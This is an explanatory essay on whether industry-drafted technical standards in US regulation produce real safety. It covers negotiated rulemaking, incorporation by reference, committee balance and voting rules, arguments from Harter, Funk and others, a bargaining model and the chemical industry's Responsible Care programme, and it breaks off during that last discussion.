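# When industry-drafted technical standards produce real safety and when they do not

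## How private parties come to write public safety rules

In the United States, companies often help to write the safety rules that bind them. For example, anyone who makes toddler beds for the American market must meet ASTM F1821, a standard from ASTM International, a private organisation whose committees include manufacturers, users and other interested people. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products, made that standard law by citing it in a regulation. The agency now cites the 2026 edition, according to the *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database*, a public register kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

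Does an arrangement like this make beds safer, or does it give the force of law to what manufacturers were doing anyway? The same question arises for refineries, boilers and power grids. It now also arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that build them, because those companies have much of the relevant expertise. Either answer is plausible, so we need to find out what separates the cases where industry drafting improves safety from those where it does not.

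Private parties draft federal rules in two main ways. An agency can convene a committee of affected interests and negotiate a text with it, or it can adopt a document that a private standards body has already written. In both cases, the agency then follows the procedure it uses for nearly all other rules.

### The ordinary procedure

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments from the public. It then publishes a final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. The final text goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of federal rules. Companies have plenty of influence because they can comment at length, but the agency writes the rule. The Act does not specify how an agency should develop its proposal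 or who should take part, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006), so an agency may consult widely or hardly at all before it publishes.

### Negotiated rulemaking

In 1982 Philip Harter, an expert in administrative law, complained of a "malaise" in this system. Agencies and affected parties dealt with each other defensively and at arm's length, and he proposed that they bargain face to face instead. The Federal Aviation Administration tried it first, in 1983, on flight and rest hours for airline pilots. Congress gave the practice a statutory framework in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 and authorised it permanently in 1996. Legislators hoped that parties who had helped to write a rule would share what they knew and would be less inclined to fight the result in court. (Researchers still disagree about whether negotiation saves time or lawsuits.)

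The head of the agency must first decide that negotiation is in the public interest. *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996*, in the U.S. Code, gives seven factors to consider:

1. whether there is a need for a rule;
2. whether the rule will significantly affect a limited number of identifiable interests;
3. whether the agency can probably assemble a balanced committee of people who can represent those interests and will negotiate in good faith;
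4. whether that committee will probably reach consensus within a fixed period;
5. whether the procedure will avoid unreasonable delay to the proposed and final rules;
6. whether the agency has adequate resources, technical help included, and will commit them;
7. whether the agency will use the committee's consensus as the basis of its proposed rule, as far as its legal obligations allow.

Only the first of these concerns the hazard, and none concerns how strict the rule should be. One critic cited by the Congressional Research Service concluded that agencies are meant to choose subjects by how likely the parties are to agree, not by how important the subjects are. That may be sensible management, but it makes negotiated rules far from a random sample, and anyone who compares them with ordinary rules has to allow for that.

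To make these judgements, the agency may use a convener, an impartial person who identifies the people the rule would significantly affect, discusses the issues with them, and reports on whether a committee is feasible. The public can ask to see the report. If the agency goes ahead, it publishes a notice naming the subject, the interests at stake and the people it proposes to seat. The public then has at least 30 days to comment. Anyone who expects the rule to affect them significantly and thinks nobody on the list represents them can apply for a seat or nominate someone else.

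The committee normally has no more than 25 members, though the agency head can allow more where the work or the balance of the membership requires it. At least one member represents the agency, with the same rights and responsibilities as the other members. A facilitator approved by consensus of the committee chairs the meetings. Members pay their own expenses, but the agency may cover travel, technical help and reasonable compensation for a member who certifies that they lack the money, provided it also finds that person necessary for adequate representation. Without this help, a small patients' group might not be able to attend months of meetings that a national trade association can easily afford.

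Consensus here means unanimous agreement among the interests represented, unless the committee agrees on another definition. Under that default, a manufacturers' association can block a text it finds too costly, a union can block one it finds too weak, and the agency can block either. The U.S. Code defines an interest as several parties with a similar point of view or a similar stake, so ten companies in the same position need not count as ten interests.

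If the committee members agree, they send the agency a report containing the proposed rule. If they don't, they may still report any points they agreed on. Before convening the committee, the agency had to consider whether it would use the agreed text "to the maximum extent possible consistent with the legal obligations of the agency". But ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, states that the agency has no duty to publish a proposed or final rule merely because a committee drafted one. A group that helped write the text may also oppose it later.

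An agency that adopts the committee's text must still publish it as a proposal and take public comments, as with any other rule. Courts give the final rule no extra deference for having been negotiated. The committee's text is therefore legally only a draft, but an agency that rewrites a unanimous draft gives up the agreement it spent months building, and I expect few agencies do that lightly.

### Incorporation by reference

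Incorporation by reference starts with standards written outside government. Hundreds of private bodies write technical standards, and companies use them to make parts fit together, settle contracts and defend themselves in court, whether or not regulators adopt them. *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* (Coglianese) reports that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits more than 230 of these bodies in the United States. ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, sets the procedures that accredited bodies must follow but does not write product standards itself. In February 2026 it required each accredited body to confirm that it complied with the 2025 edition of those procedures (ANSI, 2026).

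ANSI (2025) requires standards bodies to open participation to anyone with a direct and material interest and forbids undue financial barriers. A body must also seek a balance of interests, and it must consider at least producers, users and a general-interest category when it classifies its members. Historically, balance has meant that no category holds more than one-third of the seats on a committee that deals with safety. Enforcement is light, however, because a committee that lacks balance only has to seek more members, and nobody has to test whether one interest dominates unless an interested party complains in writing.

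Members who vote no, and outsiders who object during public comment, must get a written answer. They can also appeal, but ANSI guarantees only the right to appeal on procedural grounds. For example, someone who thinks a standard allows too wide a gap between the bars of a bed can complain that the committee ignored the objection. If the committee considered the objection and rejected it, they may have no further appeal.

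These bodies can reach consensus without unanimity. ANSI's example of an acceptable test is that a majority of the committee votes and two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour. ASTM, which wrote the toddler-bed standard, lets producers hold up to half the votes on a subcommittee and gives a company with several members there one official vote (*Committee Balance and Voting Requirements*). Under ASTM's *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026), a draft needs two-thirds approval in the subcommittee and 90% in the main committee, with 60% of ballots returned each time. Members must also consider every negative vote and find it unpersuasive before the draft can move on.

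Suppose a subcommittee has 40 votes, producers hold 20 of them, and everyone votes. Approval takes 27 votes, so the producers cannot pass a standard alone, but any 14 of them can block one. On a 30-seat committee at the one-third limit, ten producers voting together could not block a draft that all 20 other members supported, but they could if one of those 20 abstained. Balance rules of this kind protect the other members from having a standard forced on them, but do much less to help them obtain a stricter standard than producers want.

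Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in place of their own, except where that would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". The White House's Office of Management and Budget guides agencies in applying the Act through *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the first version of which predates the Act. To count as a consensus body under the Circular, an organisation must have openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus, which the Circular defines as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity".

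The exception is wide, since an agency may call a standard impractical if it would be inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another. The factors an agency weighs under the Circular include the level of protection a standard provides, the clarity of its language and the agency's own ability to enforce it. An agency therefore doesn't have to adopt a weak private standard, but if it writes its own instead, it must send the budget office a report explaining why. It doesn't have to file such an explanation when it accepts the private standard.

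Few such refusals are on record. Reczek (2025), in *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, counted 83 government standards in use in place of private ones, excluding those of the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately. The count is limited because agencies need not report a standard of their own where no similar private one exists, and it omits any private standard that an agency adopted despite considering it weak.

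Once an agency has chosen a document, it needs the approval of the Director of the Federal Register to incorporate it by reference. The legal basis is a 1966 provision of the Freedom of Information Act, which treats material as published if the people affected can reasonably get hold of it and the Director approves the reference. The private text then becomes binding law without appearing in the official code, as Bremer (2019) describes in *Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law*. Among other conditions, the agency must file a copy with the Director's office and request approval in writing, according to *When will the Director approve a publication?* (2014) in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code. A neighbouring provision requires the rule to identify the document by title, date, edition and publisher, and to make clear that the document is a requirement. The Director answers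 within 20 working days. This review covers form and access, and the agency remains responsible for judging whether the standard protects anybody.

Approval covers only one edition of a standard, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) later revisions are not incorporated automatically. If they were, a private committee could change a legal duty by ballot, without an agency decision or a chance for the public to comment. Companies and courts also need to know exactly what the law required on a given day. *Incorporation by Reference in Federal Regulations* (Bremer, 2011) explained that an agency that wants the new edition must typically go through notice and comment again, and some agencies find the burden prohibitive. Old editions can therefore stay in force long after the private body has replaced them, and readers may have to pay for the text.

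Private standards in federal law probably number in the thousands, but there is no reliable figure for those that concern safety. In November 2026 the NIST database held 20,562 records of incorporation, covering 8,719 unique standards. Neither figure is a count of private safety standards in force. The records include government documents, such as the Postal Service's mailing manual, and omit some large categories, such as the Federal Aviation Administration's airworthiness directives. NIST also describes the database as a historical collection.

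### Strict rules and enforceable rules

Rules need to be judged separately on stringency and enforceability, because knowing who wrote a rule does not show whether it is good. Stringency is how much more safely a rule requires firms to act than they already do or would without it. Enforceability is whether an inspector can detect a breach, prove it and have it punished under the rule as written.

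Suppose a rule requires factories that store solvent in tanks to inspect every tank at least once every two years and keep a signed record. An inspector can ask for the record and establish a breach in minutes, but if every factory already inspects once a year, the rule changes nothing. Taken literally, a rule requiring factories to keep the risk of a leak "as low as modern engineering permits" would demand more than most of them do. But it doesn't define how low that is or whose engineering counts, so an operator with an ordinary tank will say that it complies, and the inspector can point to nothing in the text that proves otherwise. A duty to fit a sensor that closes the inlet valve within ten seconds of a leak would be both strict and enforceable in an industry where few tanks have one.

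Real standards vary in the same way. Coglianese cites a fire code that bans open-flame devices inside a crop maze, which anyone can check by walking through the maze. He also cites an environmental management standard that requires staff whose work may significantly affect the environment to have "received appropriate training". A company and an inspector could disagree about what training is "appropriate".

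A standard can leave the method open without being vague. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to prefer performance standards, which state the required result and let the company decide how to reach it. For example, a standard might require a bed rail to withstand a stated force in a stated test. The manufacturer can choose the design, and the inspector still has something to measure. Problems arise when the required result is a matter of opinion.

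Stringency is harder to judge than enforceability, because nobody can observe what firms would have done without the rule. It has to be judged indirectly, from how many products on sale failed the requirement when it was introduced, how much firms spent to meet it, and whether the agency or dissenting committee members had asked for more. In its entry in the report by Reczek, the CPSC explains that its 2000 bunk-bed rules go beyond the ASTM standard of the time to give children more protection from entrapment. This shows that the ASTM standard required less than the agency thought necessary, but not whether the standard had improved on the beds manufacturers were already selling.

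Accident rates alone are a poor test of whether a safety rule works. Injuries in toddler beds could fall because fewer children were born, parents switched to other beds, or hospitals changed how they recorded injuries. Once a rule applies to every new bed, there are no exempt new beds to compare against. Manufacturers may also have followed the private standard for years before the agency cited it, so any improvement may have come before the law.

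It is even harder to tell whether a rule has prevented rare disasters. If an industry has major accidents at random, on average once every five years, the chance of five years without one is about 37% (e⁻¹), even if nothing has improved. Governments also tend to write rules just after an unusually high number of accidents, when the numbers would probably have fallen anyway. Accident figures are stronger evidence when a rule reached some states or products years before other similar ones, because the later ones show roughly what would have happened without it.

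## The arguments for and against letting industry draft

Because a safety rule's effect is hard to measure, lawyers have mostly argued about industry drafting from principle and from a few cases. Supporters want companies to share the drafting with other committee members, whom they count on to protect the public, but critics doubt that this is enough.

### The case for

Supporters argue from four premises that a rule drafted with industry will usually be better informed and better obeyed than one an agency writes alone.

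1. Companies and their engineers know things that agencies do not.

ACUS's *Federal Agency Interaction with Private Standard-Setting Organizations in Health and Safety Regulation* (1978), a formal recommendation to agencies, notes that members of private technical committees often have expertise that agency staff lack. More than 100,000 private standards are in use in the United States, and Bremer (2015) estimates in *A Multidimensional Problem* that federal regulations cite only 2–4% of them.

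Bremer's best example comes from pipelines. In early 2012 Congress told the federal pipeline safety agency to use only standards that the public could read for free. After more than a year and a half of talks with standards bodies, the agency still could not get free online access to several sections of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. Congress then relaxed the law to let the agency keep using them. Evidently the agency had no ready substitute. But an agency that relies on private standards has little reason to employ people who could write its own, so some of its dependence may result from the practice Bremer defends.

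An agency could also learn from industry without letting it draft. Companies can send in comments, and agencies can consult independent scientists. Harter (1982), in *Negotiating Regulations*, described several such arrangements, including a panel of seven experts, chosen from nominees of the National Academy of Sciences, to advise the CPSC on cancer and birth defects. He thought these arrangements fell short because agencies rarely have direct access to practical data and so fall back on theoretical models, while companies trying to win over an agency tend to take extreme positions. In one case he reported, an agency had based a proposed rule on theoretical data about shoring deep trenches, which did not predict what happened in shallow ones. The agency changed the rule after people with practical experience objected. Harter used the case to show that negotiators could save time and money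 on data, but he didn't discuss whether the workers in the trenches ended up safer.

2. Bargaining shows what each side values most, and so finds better trades.

Harter pointed out that if a union wants a strict rule soon and a company wants a lax rule later, an agency might compromise by imposing a lax rule soon, when both sides would have preferred a strict rule later. Suppose a lax rule on machine guards would take effect in one year and prevent 10 injuries a year, while a strict rule would take effect in four years and prevent 20 a year. Twenty years from now, the lax rule would have prevented 190 injuries and the strict one 320. The strict rule might even cost the company less, if it could buy safer machines as the old ones wore out instead of refitting the whole factory at once. An agency that didn't know how the company replaced its machines might never think of this.

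Harter also described a dispute over a uranium mine in Colorado. Conservationists had sued because they thought the government's environmental impact statement was defective. Their lawyer expected that if they won, the company would improve the document and build the mine anyway, so they negotiated instead. In return for a promise not to sue, the company agreed to study how to restore vegetation, publish its research on water quality and do its best to keep enough water flowing in a nearby creek.

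However, a trade-off may benefit some people and harm others. In the machine-guard example, the strict rule does not prevent more injuries in total than the lax one until after the seventh year, and by the end of the fourth year 30 workers have suffered injuries that the lax rule would have prevented. The company also has four years to lobby for a weaker rule. The neighbours of a mine are hard to represent, and the people affected by a national rule on consumer products are even harder to represent, because many of them don't yet know that they will ever buy one.

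Some supporters accept part of this. Peter Schuck, a law professor who proposed regulatory bargaining before Harter did, conceded in *Litigation, Bargaining, and Regulation* (1979) that pure bargaining is rational only as a reflection of the parties' interests. As *Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) recounts, he therefore proposed "structured bargaining", in which the agency would set policy limits in advance and try to give every legitimate interest a chance to take part. ("Reg neg" is lawyers' nickname for negotiated rulemaking.) An agency could use those limits to rule out a four-year delay, for instance, or to require interim protection.

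3. People comply more willingly with rules they helped to write.

For Harter, this legitimacy was the main benefit of negotiation. Inspectors can't be everywhere, so regulators depend on voluntary compliance, and he feared that a party that lost an adversarial contest would see the result as illegitimate and comply less. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) found that participants in negotiations saw the process as more legitimate and learned more from it. Jody Freeman, a law professor, had already gone further in a 1997 article on what she called collaborative governance. She wanted companies, public-interest groups and agencies to share responsibility for a rule both before and after its adoption, and to treat it as provisional.

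But most people who must obey a national rule had no part in writing it. A committee of 25 can't include thousands of companies, so trade associations often speak for them. Ellen Siegler, for example, negotiated with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for the American Petroleum Institute, as she described in *Regulatory Negotiations and Other Rulemaking Processes* (1997). Her participation would not necessarily make a refinery manager in Texas feel bound by the result. Harter had hoped that negotiation would involve decision-makers directly and rely less on intermediaries.

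Critics can also say that companies comply willingly with rules that require little of them. That can't be the whole explanation if the unions and environmental groups on the committee are satisfied too, because a weak rule would presumably disappoint them. Even so, satisfaction only shows what members think of the rule, and judging its effect on safety would still require checking facts such as how many machines have guards.

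4. Private committees can revise a standard faster than an agency can.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency in charge of workplace safety, is notoriously slow. In June 2000 its advisory committee, NACOSH, which included Harter and other members from industry, labour and the public, approved a report on how the agency wrote standards. According to EHS Today's coverage of the report, the average OSHA standard took ten years to develop, partly because of layers of review that nobody had foreseen when Congress created the agency. Private committees skip most of those reviews. If a new type of machine comes on the market, a committee that already meets regularly can vote on a change to its standard.

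When a committee revises a standard quickly, the law doesn't necessarily change quickly, because agencies must still adopt each new edition. In 1978, ACUS suggested a partial remedy for standards that two or more agencies had adopted. The agencies should invite public comments while the private committee was still considering a revision, so that they could adopt the final version without a second round. ACUS also said that if a committee did not respond promptly or adequately to a hazard, the agency should write its own rule. Otherwise, a company that wanted to avoid regulation could use a private committee to delay it.

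### The case against

Critics conclude that industry drafting tends to produce rules that suit the companies, and that the agency's approval gives those rules undeserved authority. Their argument also has four premises.

1. The companies that know most also gain most from a weak rule.

When an agency considers requiring a safety valve, the manufacturers who would have to pay for it may be the only people who know what it costs to install. They have a reason to give a high figure, and the agency may have no way to check it. Robert Hamilton, a law professor, examined how such interests affect private standards in a 1978 study of safety and health rules, a companion to that year's ACUS recommendation. ACUS warned that the search for consensus may often produce standards that are acceptable to business but unsuitable as regulation, and noted that committees had written some standards without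 relevant data on accidents and injuries.

Companies sometimes want strict rules, though. A manufacturer that already sells a safer product may want to force its rivals to match it, and an accident at one company can damage the reputation of a whole industry. These motives can push a standard above common practice, but probably not as far as the public would want, because the safer manufacturer has little reason to support a requirement above its own level. ACUS also told agencies to look out for standards that would harm competition, since a company might support a strict requirement mainly because smaller rivals could not meet it.

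ACUS recommended that agencies check each standard before adopting it, including how many injuries involved products that already met the standard, how widely companies complied with it, and who had voted against it. It also recommended that they look harder at standards that involve judgement than at those that mainly define terms or methods of measurement. For example, a committee of manufacturers can probably decide how to measure the gap between two bars of a bed without doing much harm, but it has a much larger stake in how wide the gap may be.

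These checks take staff and money, and agencies often turn to private standards because they are short of both. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating by Reference* reports that Nina Mendelson, a law professor who wants full public access to such standards, thinks agencies will probably use them more and more because it saves money. An agency with few staff and little money may therefore be more likely to adopt a private standard and less able to judge it.

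2. Unanimity gives the least willing member a veto.

Under a unanimity rule, a negotiating committee can adopt a text only if every member prefers it to what will happen if the talks fail. Suppose a union wants machine guards that would cost the industry $10 million, the agency would settle for guards costing $6 million, and the manufacturers would rather let the talks fail than spend more than $2 million. If the cheaper guards are less safe and the parties have nothing else to trade, the committee can't agree on guards costing more than $2 million. A trade association may be able to concede even less if it needs the consent of its most reluctant members.

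A veto can also block agreements that would benefit everyone. In *Bargaining Theory and Regulatory Reform*, Spence and Gopalakrishnan (2000) examined attempts to reform regulation through bargaining between public and private parties. They argued that a party may hold up a change it would gain from in order to extract further concessions. This is a problem for Harter, who expected bargaining to uncover such gains, because the parties may find a good trade and still fail to agree on how to share the benefits.

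Supporters can reply that the union has a veto too and need not accept a weak rule. The manufacturers might also agree to the $6 million guards if they had five years to install them. The problem is smaller in private standards bodies because a single objector can't stop a draft, although a large enough group of producers can.

But equal votes don't give the parties equal power. If there is no rule yet and the talks fail, the manufacturers carry on as before, while the union's members go on working at unguarded machines. So the union may accept $2 million worth of guards rather than get none. The manufacturers would have much less bargaining power if they expected the agency to order the $6 million guards itself if the talks failed.

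3. Public-interest groups cannot staff every committee.

A small consumer group may have only one person to cover dozens of products. ACUS acknowledged in 1978 that standards bodies had trouble getting effective participation from consumers, employees and small businesses. Negotiated rulemaking may be particularly demanding. Schuck and Kochevar cite a study in which Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin found that participants in negotiated rulemaking spent nearly twice as large a share of their resources as participants in ordinary rulemaking.

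According to Schuck and Kochevar, the law and economics scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman was among the first to compare negotiated rulemaking with corporatism, in a sceptical 1994 article. Under corporatism, which is common in parts of Europe, the government makes policy by bargaining with large organisations such as unions and employers' associations. It works best for people represented by an organisation. Schuck and Kochevar accept that negotiation favours organised groups over individuals, but they regard such groups as legitimate participants in a democracy.

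Defenders of industry drafting have a stronger reply, that ordinary rulemaking is unequal too. Shapiro (2019), in *Law, Expertise and Rulemaking Legitimacy*, cites a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. Businesses filed 81% of the comments and had 170 times as many communications with the agency as public-interest groups did. Those figures cover only ordinary rulemaking, so they can't show that committees are worse. An environmental group with one of 25 committee seats and a veto may well have more influence than it would by sending a letter.

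Taking part still requires somebody who can attend every meeting and understand the engineering. An agency can cover the cost of this on its own committees, but private bodies have to raise the money themselves. Bremer notes that many of them fund their work by selling standards. If they lost that income and charged more for participation instead, they would drive away the small businesses and public-interest advocates they have spent decades trying to attract.

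4. An agency that brokers a deal stops asking what the statute requires.

William Funk, a law professor, developed this argument from the EPA's negotiation over smoke from wood-burning stoves in the 1980s. As Shapiro recounts, the agency's rule required manufacturers to fit smoke-reducing equipment and label their stoves as compliant. Funk argued that the Clean Air Act gave the EPA no authority to set manufacturing requirements for the stoves or to ban the sale of those that failed them. The rule also forbade people to use non-compliant stoves, but the agency could enforce it only against manufacturers. Nobody challenged the rule in court.

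Funk made a broader complaint in his 1997 article "Bargaining Toward the New Millennium". Congress gives an agency a purpose, such as clean air, and expects it to use its expertise to serve that purpose. In a negotiation, he wrote, the agency sinks "to the level of a mere participant", and its main task is to carry out whatever the group agrees. Shapiro adds that safety laws favor protecting people. If the committee treats clean air as merely what the environmental group at the table wants, it may bargain away something that Congress has already decided.

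Funk also objected to how the EPA explained the stove rule. By his account, the negotiators used data as bargaining chips, and the agency then presented the results to the public as its own reasoned analysis. He called that explanation "a fictional narrative". If he was right, an official who later looked up why the rule set a particular limit would find a scientific reason that had not determined the limit.

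The charge has had some judicial support. An Education Department official had promised the industry that the agency would follow a committee's consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to, and in a 1996 case Judge Richard Posner wrote that this sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?*, by Coglianese, raises a similar worry that officials who seek consensus become facilitators instead of accountable decision makers.

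Schuck and Kochevar think these objections are mistaken. A negotiated rule still has to go through public comment, and a court can still strike it down. Posner's own court held that the official's promise was not enforceable. They also doubt that agencies left to themselves are as rational as Funk supposes. In their view, agencies often use technical reasons to hide deals between interest groups, and a negotiation at least lets the public see who made the deal. Freeman and Langbein argue that data from negotiations contradict the charge of abdication.

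Shapiro is not persuaded, because he thinks that once the agency and the main parties have settled on a text, they are unlikely to move far from it, whatever the comments say. He also notes that committee members promise in advance not to sue over a final rule that matches their text. The 1990 Act doesn't forbid them to oppose it later, but a court can only review a rule that somebody challenges, and the organisations best able to challenge it were probably on the committee. Even when someone does sue, the court asks whether the rule is lawful and adequately explained, and a weak rule can pass both tests.

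Still, if Funk is right about the Clean Air Act, the stove committee agreed to duties that the EPA had no power to impose on manufacturers, so his argument doesn't show that negotiated rules are weak. His evidence supports a stronger criticism of enforcement, because the rule banned the use of certain stoves but the agency could not apply the ban to their owners.

### What the two sides disagree about

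Part of this dispute is about values. Harter thought a rule gains legitimacy from the agreement of the people it affects, while Funk thought its legitimacy could come only from the statute. No study will settle that disagreement, but the two sides also disagree about facts.

Harter and the critics disagree about whether industry drafting lowers stringency. If Harter is right, committees should often agree to stricter requirements than the agency would have imposed, in exchange for more time or a freer choice of method. If the critics are right, most agreed texts should stay close to what the companies on the committee already do. The agency's earlier drafts and the demands that unions or consumer groups dropped during the talks would help show which view is right. The number of signatures on the final text would not help, since both sides expect agreement to be possible.

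Letting industry draft a standard may help or harm enforcement. Harter believed that negotiators would attend to details that opponents in a formal proceeding overlook. Someone who runs a machine every day may notice that a guard will pass inspection and then come off in the first week. But negotiators can also use vague wording to end an argument. A union and a manufacturer can both sign a rule that calls for "adequate" guards because each expects to interpret the word in its own way. ACUS advised agencies that liked the substance of a private standard but found its language unclear to work with the committee on clearer wording, and to rewrite it themselves if that failed. Researchers can check the record to see whether agencies do this and whether they win cases under the resulting text.

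The answers probably vary with the kind of rule and with who drafts it. Companies have less to gain by distorting a method of measurement than by weakening a limit. A consumer group with a paid engineer, or an agency with its own accident data, can contest a cost estimate that a volunteer would have to accept. The most important factor may be whether the companies believe the government will write a strict rule without them if the talks fail.

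## The view that it depends on the government's power to act alone

Other scholars think each side is right about some cases. In their view, companies will agree to strict rules and follow them if the government can credibly impose its own rule when the private one is missing or too weak (a "backstop"), and if someone outside the industry can see what the companies do.

The best-known version of this view comes from *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. Ten years earlier, Braithwaite had proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules. As a chapter in *Regulatory Theory* explains, he still gave the state a central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

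### Escalating sanctions and a third party

Suppose an inspector finds that a factory has taken the guards off its machines. Ayres and Braithwaite would have the inspector first try to persuade the manager to put them back. If that fails, the agency sends a warning, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the factory's licence. They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, with persuasion.

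An agency that punishes every fault makes honest managers resentful and secretive, while one that only persuades invites dishonest ones to cheat. Intermediate penalties matter too, because if an agency can only close the factory, the manager knows it won't do so over one missing machine guard and can ignore the agency.

Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to the choice of who writes the rules. A government could begin by letting an industry regulate itself. If that failed, it could require each company to write its own rules and submit them for official approval. If that also failed, it could write the rules itself. Companies would have a reason to make self-regulation work because they would prefer it to the later steps.

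This approach depends on officials who know the companies well and have discretion to go easy on them. Those conditions also make regulatory capture more likely, where regulation favors the industry's interests over the public's. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a full third party. In a factory, the group might be a union. It would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on the negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take a company to court. If the inspector ignored the missing guards, the union could sue the company. Other groups could compete for the role, so a union that grew too friendly with the company might lose it.

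A seat on a negotiated rulemaking committee gives a group much less than this. The group can usually veto the text, but it gains no power to enforce the rule.

Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that their case for tripartism was purely theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, objects that they did not take seriously enough the many subtle influences of interest groups. For example, a union that can sue over machine guards might drop the case in return for higher pay. Competition between groups would help only if the workers found out about the deal.

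Most later writers ignored this half of the book. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential*, argued that they had largely reduced responsive regulation to the pyramid. That is a serious loss, because without the third party the pyramid involves only the official and the company. But John Braithwaite kept working on the role of outsiders, and *Responsive regulation*, on his website, includes a later pyramid of "networked escalation", linked to his work on developing economies.

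Researchers have also tried to list the conditions under which industries regulate themselves well. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, management professor Andrew King says that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and have a forum for changing the rules. Mascini reviewed the literature in *What should governments take into account* and found that self-regulation works better in small, homogeneous industries with an obvious interest in fixing the problem, such as ten similar companies that would all lose customers after one accident.

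Impartial evaluation is hard to arrange. McAllister (2014), in *Harnessing Private Regulation*, examined eight federal programmes, including ones for medical devices and organic food, in which private inspectors check whether companies meet a standard. In six of them, a company that wants to show it complies must hire one of these inspectors. An inspector who depends on the company for business has a reason to be lenient, and McAllister advised agencies to commit to overseeing the inspectors.

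### A simple model of the bargain

Suppose an industry and an agency are negotiating a safety rule. If the talks fail, the agency will impose its own rule with probability *p*, at a cost of *C* to the industry, and otherwise there will be no rule. Failure therefore costs the industry *pC* on average. If the companies care only about average cost, they will accept any agreed rule that costs them up to *pC*.

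Suppose *C* is $100 million. The companies will accept a rule costing up to $80 million if *p* is 0.8, but only up to $10 million if *p* is 0.1. Even with the same members and engineers, the most expensive rule the committee could agree to would cost eight times as much in the first case as in the second.

This is an upper limit, not a forecast, because the companies would rather pay $5 million than $80 million, and the result depends on how hard the other members push. Cost also does not measure safety, since $10 million spent on good guards may prevent more injuries than $50 million spent on paperwork.

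It is easy to overestimate *p*, which has to cover every step between the failed talks and a binding rule. If the agency has a 90% chance of issuing its rule, an 80% chance of then successfully defending it in court, and a 70% chance that the next administration leaves it alone, *p* is only about 0.5 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Delay also weakens the threat. If the rule would take ten years, once the average for an OSHA workplace safety standard, and companies discount future costs at 7% a year, a threat that would be worth $80 million if the rule took effect today is worth only about $41 million.

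Exaggerating *C* is, on its own, bad bargaining by the industry. Suppose the companies tell the agency that its rule would cost $200 million, when the true figure is $100 million. If the agency believed them and thought *p* was 0.8, it would conclude that the companies could accept a rule costing $160 million.

Companies gain from exaggerating a rule's cost when doing so lowers *p*. Suppose the agency's rule would bring benefits worth $150 million, and officials will approve it only if the benefits exceed the costs. The rule meets that test at its true cost but not at the cost the companies claim. If the false figure cuts *p* from 0.8 to 0.1, the most expensive compromise the companies will accept falls from $80 million to $10 million. Companies can also exaggerate the cost of a compromise. If they claim that $20 million worth of guards would cost $80 million, an agency that can't check will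 think they won't accept anything more expensive. An agency therefore needs its own cost data as well as its legal powers.

Companies might accept a cost above *pC* to protect the industry's reputation or to burden rivals whose products are less safe, but the model omits both motives. It also omits liability. If a $40 million rule would save the companies $30 million in damages to injured workers, its net cost to them is $10 million. They would accept it even at *p* = 0.1, if *C* is also net of savings on damages.

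The model also assumes that *p* is fixed, but companies can change it by acting first. McAllister notes that industries may develop private regulation to pre-empt government rules. A modest voluntary code might persuade politicians that the problem is being dealt with, and the companies would then have little reason to agree to anything stricter.

The model's most misleading simplification is that it treats an industry as one person. Suppose 100 equal companies face the $80 million threat, or $800,000 each, and could remove it by spending $500,000 each on safety. Together they would gain by spending the money. But if the threat would disappear even if one company spent nothing, each company would do better to let the other 99 pay.

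### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies faced this problem in the 1980s. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

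The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no emissions limits. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and the programme did not require outside verification. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

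King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of emissions that factories must report by law. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry, and tested whether members of Responsible Care (130 companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996) cleaned up faster than non-members.

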